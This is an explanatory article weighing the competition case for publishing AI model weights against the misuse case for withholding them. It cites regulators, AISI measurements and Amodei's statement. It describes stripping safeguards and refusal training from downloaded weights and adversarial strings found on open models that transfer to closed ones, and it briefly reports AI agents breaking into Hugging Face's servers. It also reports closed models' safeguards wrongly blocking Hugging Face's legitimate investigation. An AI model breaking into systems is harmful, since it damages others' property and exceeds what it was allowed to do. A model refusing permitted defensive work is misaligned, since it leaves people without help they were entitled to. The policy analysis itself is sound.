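# Open-weight AI models: the competition case for releasing them and the misuse case for restricting them

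## Open weights, closed models and the two arguments about them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does with any input. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights, and the biggest have trillions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through an app or a paid interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their most capable models this way. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish the weights of their flagship models, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI publish the weights of some of theirs.

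Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether developers should keep publishing weights as models become more capable. Competition regulators have tended to see published weights as a check on the largest technology firms. Many safety researchers and some developers want to keep the weights of dangerous models private.

The weights of an "open-weight" model are available to download, whatever the licence. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label that also requires free licensing, code and information about the training data, though people still dispute its meaning.

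### What a downloaded copy allows

A customer of a closed model sends questions to the developer's computers and gets answers back. The developer can block a request or close the account, and decides when to change the model or switch it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights has the model itself. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every dealing with it.

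Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines, so a hospital, for example, can use it without sending patient data to the developer. They can also adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the task at hand. Developers cannot change or retire a model that others already hold, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted as a real benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

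Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove the safeguards that developers use to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Filters, account monitoring and bans all depend on control over access, which the developer loses once others have copies of the weights. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights, but AISI notes that people who have them can often reverse it easily. Cappos went further and called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless".

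People have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, as CBS News reported, so the company turned to open-weight models.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest flagship, are 2.8 trillion numbers that take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even heavily compressed, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a single consumer graphics card. Smaller models do run at home. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer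 graphics card matched frontier performance (the level of the most capable models) within a year or less.

### The AI stack, hosts and distillation

Economists and regulators often describe the AI industry as a stack of layers. Chips, which Nvidia dominates, are at the bottom. Cloud computing is the next layer, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres full of those chips. Models come next, and applications built on them, such as coding assistants or customer-service tools, are at the top. The market for these applications is "downstream" of the models. Some companies work on several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains its Gemini models and sells office software that uses them.

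The leading open-weight models are so large that most businesses using them go through a host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. Only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it has chosen, can host that model, but any company with the hardware can host an open-weight one within the terms of its licence. Several hosts can therefore sell access to the same open-weight model and compete on price.

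A hypothetical start-up that drafts insurance appeals for dental clinics could buy access to a closed model and have a product working within days. It would be using some of the best technology available, and the developer would look after the servers and safeguards. But the start-up would also depend on the developer's later decisions about prices, terms and when to retire the model, and the developer might one day sell a dental product of its own.

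The start-up could build on Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Moonshot's own paid interface charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, according to *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* in the Panamanian newspaper Metro Libre (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). If its customers' work took a billion tokens of input and 200 million of output a month, the start-up's monthly bill would be about $4,000. If Moonshot raised the price, the start-up could keep the same model and move to another host, or run it on rented servers. It could also fine-tune the model on its past appeals. Moonshot's licence lets a small company do all of this free of charge. However, a firm that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display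 the model's name.

Price alone is not enough to choose between models, because they differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of security tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The saving applies only to tasks that GLM-5.2 can do.

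Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The dental start-up might have a large model write several thousand sample letters and train a small, cheap model to imitate them. A company that trails the frontier can do the same on a much larger scale and learn from a closed model without seeing its weights, which gives closed developers a reason to object. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that closed developers sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers, who could then distill their models legally.

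### The two arguments

The competition case is that a few companies control the chips, the cloud services and the best closed models. Those companies could raise prices for every business that depends on them, or favour their own products over a customer's. Published weights give customers an alternative that nobody can later withdraw.

The misuse case is that a very capable model could help someone do things such as break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban abusers and fix weak safeguards. A developer who has published the weights can't do any of this for copies people have already downloaded, so on this argument, weights with dangerous capabilities should stay private.

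Both cases rest on the fact that a developer permanently loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The weight each case deserves depends on how capable the model is and on what people could already do with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools.

### From the 2023 executive order to Kimi K3

In his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, responded in July 2024 by recommending monitoring the risks and not restricting weights for the time being. The same month, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, published a statement on the benefits of open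 weights for competition.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and R1 drew worldwide attention. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that two 2026 models, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the change they describe helps to explain why the dispute returned.

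The debate over open weights returned in July 2026, after Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of the month. The company conceded that the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claimed frontier-level performance in some categories. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which further complicates the debate in Washington.

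### The leading open-weight models and the release lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro has been the top open-weight model since Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. When it appeared in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests, according to *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* on the Belarusian site kv.by. That put it fourth among all models, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Other strong open-weight models from China include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The best American one is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December.

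The release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag roughly measures how much quality a business gives up by choosing open weights. It also gives security officials time to prepare, which the NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge this, it re-estimated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required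 a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Even six months may underestimate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests, and closed developers do not always release their best models. An average over many subjects also doesn't measure performance on any one dangerous task. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure the gap had widened a little.

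AISI measured only cyber capabilities, where the gap had narrowed. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks. The one it describes in detail has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. These comparisons give the range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

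AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer network simulations, and they lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. The open-weight models may be slightly stronger than they appeared, because AISI made no special effort to get their best performance. AISI also warns that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

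In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported for Epoch that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it is weak evidence that the gap has grown again.

The newest general figure for the lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), one researcher's calculation from a public index. It found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at a level that Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the Kimi weights, and it has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counts from the closed model's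 public release, but developers may have reached the same scores in private well before that.

A three-month lag in general ability does not imply a three-month lag in cybersecurity, as Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of the version it published. In the results that IT之家 printed, that version scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, it scores 74.7 against Astra's 100. The removal had a limited effect, though. On Moonshot's own test on recently discovered software vulnerabilities, the published version solved 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for the version that kept the data and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

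## The competition case: open weights as a check on the largest firms

Competition regulators made their fullest argument for open weights on 10 July 2024, when staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published a blog post called "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" (a foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which others build products). The staff expected open weights to encourage innovation and competition, widen consumers' choice and reduce costs, as open-source software had done. They added that some open-weight models run on a person's own device instead of a company's servers, which helps privacy and security and makes the models easier to audit. They were more cautious in their conclusion, where they wrote that open-weight models "have the potential" to bring such benefits.

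The staff also warned that lower costs and barriers would help people who use AI for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Three weeks later, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, addressed that warning in *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (2024), telling the commissioners that they could deal with such harms under existing law. The FTC can act against practices that mislead consumers and against "unfair" practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Jung preferred these powers to new laws such as California's SB 1047, a bill he thought would have punished well-meaning developers for other people's misuse. His approach works better against a company that runs a scam with an open-weight model than against an anonymous person with a downloaded copy,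 whom the FTC would first have to find.

### Khan's speech to the start-ups

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, argued the point more forcefully on 25 July 2024 in a speech to founders at Y Combinator, a San Francisco investor in start-ups (Khan, 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). She began by saying that building a foundation model takes scarce engineers, expensive computing and a great deal of data, all of which the biggest technology companies already had. "If you control the raw materials, you can control the market", she said, and smaller companies without the infrastructure would be shut out.

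She argued that open weights would let those smaller companies skip the most expensive step. Start-ups could spend their money on their products, and their investors could back new uses of AI instead of paying for one more model. Start-ups would also be less vulnerable to a supplier suddenly charging much more for access. Open weights, she said, could free them from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers".

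Khan cited Linux as a precedent, the free operating system that volunteers and companies have developed for more than 30 years. It runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN, and she thought that some of Y Combinator's most successful companies might never have existed without open-source software. The comparison is limited because anyone can run Linux on an ordinary computer for next to nothing, while the largest open-weight models need a rack of specialised chips. Khan also said that the definition of "open source" does not apply neatly to AI, which is why the FTC used the term "open-weights models".

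She also listed three problems. Ownership matters because some firms follow "open-first, closed-later" strategies and end that openness once customers depend on them. Licences matter because a developer can publish weights on terms that stop others from using them to compete. Criminals can also use open models, and she said they were already cloning voices for fraud and making sexual images of people, including children, without consent.

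These are serious crimes, but they are the kind a consumer protection agency deals with. Khan did not discuss attacks on computer networks or biological weapons, which are central to the misuse case. Her speech therefore shows that she thought the benefits of openness were worth the risk of more fraud and abuse, but not how she would have weighed them against a model that could help someone cause a disaster.

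### How rivalry among hosts lowers prices

The price argument starts from the difference between the large, one-time cost of training a model and the small cost per token of serving it, which means running it to answer customers' requests. The NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its July 2024 report, compares models with books and television shows, which are also expensive to make and cheap to copy. It puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million.

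Markets with this cost structure tend to end up with a few large sellers. A company with many customers can spread the training cost across them, then invest its profits in a better model and pull further ahead. Public funding is far too small to close the gap. The NTIA estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion in 2024 on AI chips alone, while the US government had sought $2.6 billion over six years for a shared national research facility.

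Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any host with suitable hardware can serve the model without paying for its training. Because the hosts are all selling the same model, they have to compete on price, speed and reliability. If one charges far more than its costs, another can undercut it, so the price falls towards the cost of serving.

A hypothetical firm that translates technical manuals uses a billion tokens a month. A closed model costs it $10 per million tokens, or $10,000 a month. Suppose an open-weight model does the work equally well and either model costs $1 per million tokens to serve. The first host to offer the open-weight model might charge $6, which leaves $5 above the cost of serving. A second host can then win customers at $4, and a third at $2.50. The undercutting stops when the margin only just covers the hosts' overheads, say at $1.50. The firm now pays $1,500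 a month and saves $102,000 a year.

Competition among hosts also protects the firm after it has chosen a model. Suppose the firm had spent $30,000 fitting its software to the closed model, and moving to another closed model would cost the same again. If the developer raised its price from $10 to $12, the firm would pay an extra $2,000 a month. Even if a competitor still charged $10 for an equally good model, the firm would need 15 months to recover the cost of moving, so it might well stay. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier takes advantage of money the customer has already sunk into the relationship. If an open-weight host tried this, the firm, like the dental start-up, could switch to another host of the same model and change little more than its account details.

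The NTIA's further claim that companies building on open models can switch between models without added cost is too strong. Moving between hosts of one model is easy, but a different model, open or closed, answers differently, so the firm would have to test and adjust its product again.

Open-weight models can also lower prices for customers who never use them. The closed developer can charge the translation firm at most the hosts' price, plus what the closed model's better quality is worth to the firm, plus the cost of moving. If the firm values the extra quality at $3 per million tokens and moving costs nothing, the closed developer loses the firm's business at any price above $4.50. This limit therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. When they trail by three months, the extra quality is probably worth little for routine translation, but it could be worth a great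 deal for work that only the newest models can do.

### What the price argument leaves out

The hosts' extra 50 cents covers their overheads, and none of it goes to the developer that trained the open-weight model. The closed developer earns $9,000 a month from the translation firm above the cost of serving it. At that rate, it would need about 930 such customers for a year to recover a training cost of $100 million. If competition forced its price down to $1.50 too, it could not recover any of that cost from sales.

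Customers do save money, but only while some developer is willing to keep training models and giving them away. The NTIA reports a concern that customers who move to open models would deprive developers of revenue and discourage expensive research. Developers can earn some money back through arrangements such as Moonshot's paid interface and its separate agreements with larger hosts. If a developer charges hosts for such an agreement, it recovers part of its training cost, but the hosts' costs rise and so will the price to customers. A developer could also use the agreement to decide which large hosts may compete, the sort of licence term Khan warned about.

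The mechanism also needs enough hosts. Serving a model that takes up terabytes requires data-centre hardware, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of it. Civil-liberties groups told the NTIA that no rule obliges the cloud companies to offer open models, and that these companies could make rival models harder or more expensive to use than their own. If there are only a few hosts, each can expect the others to respond to a price cut with their own, so prices may stay well above cost.

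The NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the industry that builds the most advanced models much, because computing and other resources would remain scarce. But it thought markets for products built on models could become more competitive, even if only a few foundation models existed. It also saw a risk that many new applications would make the industry look more competitive than it was, while a few companies still controlled most of the computing and skilled staff.

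### What other competition authorities endorsed

Other authorities were more worried about the lower layers of the stack, and they said less about open weights than people sometimes assume. Two days before her speech, Khan signed a joint statement with the heads of competition enforcement at the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) never mentions open weights or open-source AI, and uses the word "open" only in the phrase "fair, open, and competitive markets".

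The four enforcers were concerned that a few firms might control chips, computing, data and expertise, and that companies already dominant in digital markets might extend their power into AI. They also feared that large firms could use partnerships and investments to neutralise challengers. In response, they set out the principles of fair dealing, interoperability (products from different companies working together) and choice. Open weights would serve interoperability and choice, since customers can run the same model in many places and leave a supplier they dislike. But closed developers could also partly meet these principles, for example by letting customers move their data and not tying one product to another.

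The enforcers also promised to scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security. They were probably thinking of dominant firms that cite security as a reason to shut out rivals. Supporters of open weights could extend that suspicion to closed developers who cite misuse as a reason to keep weights private, because those developers also gain commercially from doing so. But a commercial motive doesn't make the security claim false, and the enforcers did not apply the principle to publishing weights.

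In September 2023 the CMA proposed principles for the AI industry, including a "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed source models", according to Conventus Law's *Guiding the Development of AI*. It kept that wording when it confirmed the principles in April 2024, as Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* reports. In *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA called open-source models "an important force for competition and innovation". It did not ask developers to publish weights, however, and it treated closed models as a legitimate business.

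The CMA's main concern was that firms with power over computing or access to customers would use it to limit competition. It had counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also ran catalogues that gave customers access to other companies' models, including open ones, and the CMA thought these might eventually become a way to control distribution. That possibility weakens the price argument, because a host that owns the main catalogue has less reason to fear that rivals will undercut it.

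The number of open models is a poor measure of how much they restrain the largest firms. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) cites a Stanford tally of 52 open-source models and 21 closed or limited ones released since September 2023, but it also notes that people still widely regarded GPT-4, a closed model, as a leader. Businesses choose a model for how well it does their work, so many weaker alternatives won't stop the developer of the best one from charging a high price.

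### The removal of the staff post

The FTC under the Trump administration took the staff post down in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which drew on reporting by Wired. Two other posts from Khan's time, both on harm that AI could do to consumers, had disappeared in August. The agency had already deleted more than 300 posts in March, many critical of large technology and AI companies. When Gizmodo asked for an explanation, it received an automatic reply about the government shutdown.

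The removal is poor evidence that the administration had turned against open weights. Its AI Action Plan, published earlier in 2025, encouraged companies to release open models and used the FTC's phrase "open weights". *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* reports that Douglas Farrar, who had run the FTC's public affairs office, told TechCrunch he was shocked to see the agency "so out of line with the Trump White House". The FTC may have been removing Khan's work regardless of its content. Her speech to the start-ups, which makes the argument more fully, remained on the agency's website.

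The plan and the post gave different reasons for supporting open weights. Khan wanted to protect small companies from powerful ones, while the plan's aims were fast growth and competition with China. A letter from the industry gave both reasons a year later.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The industry's letter against prohibiting open weights is dated 24 July 2026. Anthropic did not sign it. An early copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and Y Combinator, where Khan had given her speech. More companies joined within days. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250, with Amazon, Google, OpenAI, the chip maker AMD and SpaceX among the additions.

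The signatories repeat much of the FTC's argument in broader terms. They claim that open weights create rivalry among model developers and also in chips, cloud computing, applications and services. They say customers can choose a model of the right size and price for each job, and pay for the most capable models only when they need them. Customers can also keep control of their data, avoid depending on one provider, and own the improvements they make. The letter gives no figures to support these claims. The claim about chips and cloud computing is the hardest to accept, because open-weight models still need chips, and Nvidia has so far supplied most of them. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had told the NTIA that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing and specialised hardware, and the agency thought the question needed further study.

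The list of signatories also complicates the idea that open weights are a check on the largest firms. Khan spoke of "cloud gatekeepers", but the three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, signed the letter. They rent out the computers on which customers run open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips whichever model succeeds. Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, also on the later list, depend on developers continuing to publish weights. These interests do not refute the argument, and many other signatories are the small companies Khan had in mind. But the three cloud companies would be unlikely to campaign for something that seriously threatened their cloud businesses. If open weights restrain anyone, they are more likely to restrain companies that earn most of their money by selling access to closed models.

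The signatories ask governments to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique for improving and testing models, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying from closed models instead of a general ban. Distillation helps poorer rivals catch up, but it reduces what the leader can earn from having trained its model, which again raises the problem of who pays for training.

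The signatories admit that open weights carry risks but argue that closed models are not safe by default either. Outsiders can break into closed models or misuse them, and the models can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. If most of an economy relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many more researchers can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Defenders also have capable tools of their own, as Hugging Face, one of the first signatories, had found when it investigated the July break-in.

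The defensive argument is strong where defenders can act on what they learn. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in its own network can repair it. The comparison with open-source software, which the signatories also make, is weaker. When volunteers find a bug in Linux, its maintainers publish a fix and users install it. A researcher who finds that an open-weight model gives dangerous help can warn its developer, who may correct the next version, but criminals can keep using the old one.

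The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard works reasonably well for fraud, where each case does limited harm and the authorities can learn from it. It is much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the demonstrated harm could be the attack itself. The letter argues against a general ban on open weights but does not address what a developer should do when its own tests find such a capability.

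## The misuse case: why some weights should not be published

Safety researchers were asking what a developer should do with a dangerous model well before the industry wrote its letter. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not publish some future models, "at least not initially". They used "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's design and weights freely available, whatever the licence, so their argument applies to open-weight models in general.

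The 2023 paper "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" accepts that open-source software has done much more good than harm, and says the same of most AI models released by then. It warns of "extreme risks", meaning serious physical harm or the disruption of services that a society depends on. It does not claim that any model available in 2023 was already too dangerous to publish.

The argument has four premises:

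1. A sufficiently capable model could help a few people cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies and cannot cut anyone off.
4. At some level of capability, the expected harm from publishing the weights exceeds the benefit.

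If all four premises are true, developers should keep the weights of models above that level private. The premises about safeguards and monitoring are the least controversial. People disagree much more about how much a model would help an attacker, and whether that help outweighs what everyone else gains from having the weights.

### What developers lose when they publish

A developer's filters are separate from the model, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its filter by deleting a single line of code, according to Seger and colleagues.

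Refusal training takes more work to remove, but enough fine-tuning can undo it in any model, so Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make removal expensive. But in a 2026 RAND interview, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra described removing the safeguards from the models her team had tested as "pretty trivial and low-cost".

Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities that the published model lacked. This takes suitable data and some expertise, but it costs far less than training a model from scratch. A developer who tests only the original version may therefore underestimate what others can make it do.

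Public weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, which gives it a chance to notice misuse and respond. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News reports that the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot could not have done this for people running Kimi on their own machines. But Claude's safeguards had not prevented the misuse from starting, and Guerra points out that closed models are not tamper-proof.

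One way to avoid the problem is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards reveals nothing. Casper and colleagues report that this works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and that results for narrower topics are mixed. The approach is less promising for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and a model that knows nothing about breaking into networks won't be much use for protecting them.

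### Who gains more from a published model

Publishing a model gives it to both attackers and defenders, so the effect depends on which group gains more. Researchers call this the offence-defence balance. Seger and colleagues draw their account of it from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask five questions about any publication. Could attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway? Can they understand and apply it? How many more people will work on defences once it is public? Do effective defences exist? How easily can those defences reach everyone who needs them?

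Publishing a flaw in ordinary software is usually justified, because attackers would probably find it on their own and a repair usually removes it. AI models are harder to repair, because researchers often cannot find the cause of a harmful behaviour inside the model. Even after a repair, criminals can keep the old version. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would favour attackers more as models became more capable.

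That conclusion is mainly about flaws in the model itself. The industry letter's signatories were thinking of defenders who use a model to protect their own systems. Whether this works depends on what the defender is trying to protect, and the answer differs between biology and cybersecurity.

### Biological weapons

The fear is that a model could give expert advice to someone who wants to cause an epidemic but lacks the training. Much of the relevant information is already public, but a novice lacks the ability to put it together and to work out why an experiment has failed. Scientists usually learn these skills through years in a laboratory.

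The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The timing fits a forecast from Anthropic, quoted by Seger and colleagues in 2023, that put the danger two to three years away. But the safeguards were a precaution, and the companies had not shown that their models gave such help.

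Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" toward a biological attack. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers cannot safely or legally test the whole process, so they measure how much a model helps people with harmless tasks that need similar skills. Some of these studies have found substantial help, and others have found little or none. The first premise is therefore plausible but unproven for biology.

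The case for expecting attack to outpace defence is stronger in biology. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", whereas defence requires detection, vaccination and treatment. A vaccine maker with the same model as the attacker might design a vaccine sooner, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study which found that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

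Defenders can do a lot before an attack. Guerra's team proposes limiting access to dangerous information, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for early signs of misuse, and preparing to respond quickly and identify the attacker. Only the first depends much on keeping models closed. If the others worked well, publishing a capable model would be less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures are still uneven and largely untested, which is a reason to withhold weights for now and reconsider later.

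Restricting general-purpose models would also leave many specialised tools available. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Supporters of the misuse case can reply that a model that explains things in plain language helps a novice more than a program written for biologists does. However, agents built on general-purpose models can now operate such programs for their users.

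### Cyberattacks

The worry in cybersecurity is that models will find software weaknesses, write malicious code and let a small group attack many more targets at once, which could include hospitals and power grids. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI, but could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion.

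When they published in February 2026, they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and they thought models still lost track of long operations and recovered badly from simple mistakes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, so that assessment is a poor guide to what models can do now.

The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge for software flaws, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair them. Suppose a model can find a flaw in software used by 1,000 clinics. If the supplier finds it first, it can issue a repair, which perhaps 700 clinics install within a month. Publishing the model could therefore leave those 700 safer than before and put the other 300 in more danger, because anyone with a copy can find the flaw too.

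Bengio and colleagues add that organisations in critical sectors need to know that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there are no standard methods for checking AI tools. Attackers can use the tools without waiting for such checks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Opinion polling is weak evidence here, because the balance between attackers and defenders depends so much on how fast people install patches.

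Some opponents of publishing weights would instead give defenders privileged access to closed models. This could preserve much of the defensive benefit, but defenders would depend on the developer to recognise them as defenders, which did not happen for Hugging Face in July.

### When the expected harm exceeds the benefit

The benefit to weigh against the risk of misuse is what people gain from having the weights beyond what a closed version would give them. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. Patients can benefit from the drugs even if only a few approved scientists can use the system.

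Suppose that publishing a model's weights would be worth $5 billion a year more to its users than selling access to it, and that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Publication would then be worthwhile only if it raised the annual chance of such a pandemic by less than one in two thousand. If it raised the chance by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, twice the benefit, and the developer should keep the weights private.

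No existing test can tell these probabilities apart. This is the weakest point in the misuse case, because a reader who accepts every other premise can still reasonably support or oppose publication. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks. Developers have since published the weights of much more capable models without any known catastrophe of this kind. That counts against the most alarming forecasts, but a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a one-in-a-thousand chance each year.

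Nevertheless, AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Amodei's response to the industry letter is the best-known recent version of the misuse case, and it is milder than many accounts suggest. He wrote it after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. In the statement, published on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

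His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. It would not matter whether that government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. His second fear was misuse for cyber or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, for the reasons in the second and third premises and because nobody can withdraw published weights. But he thought banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

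He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

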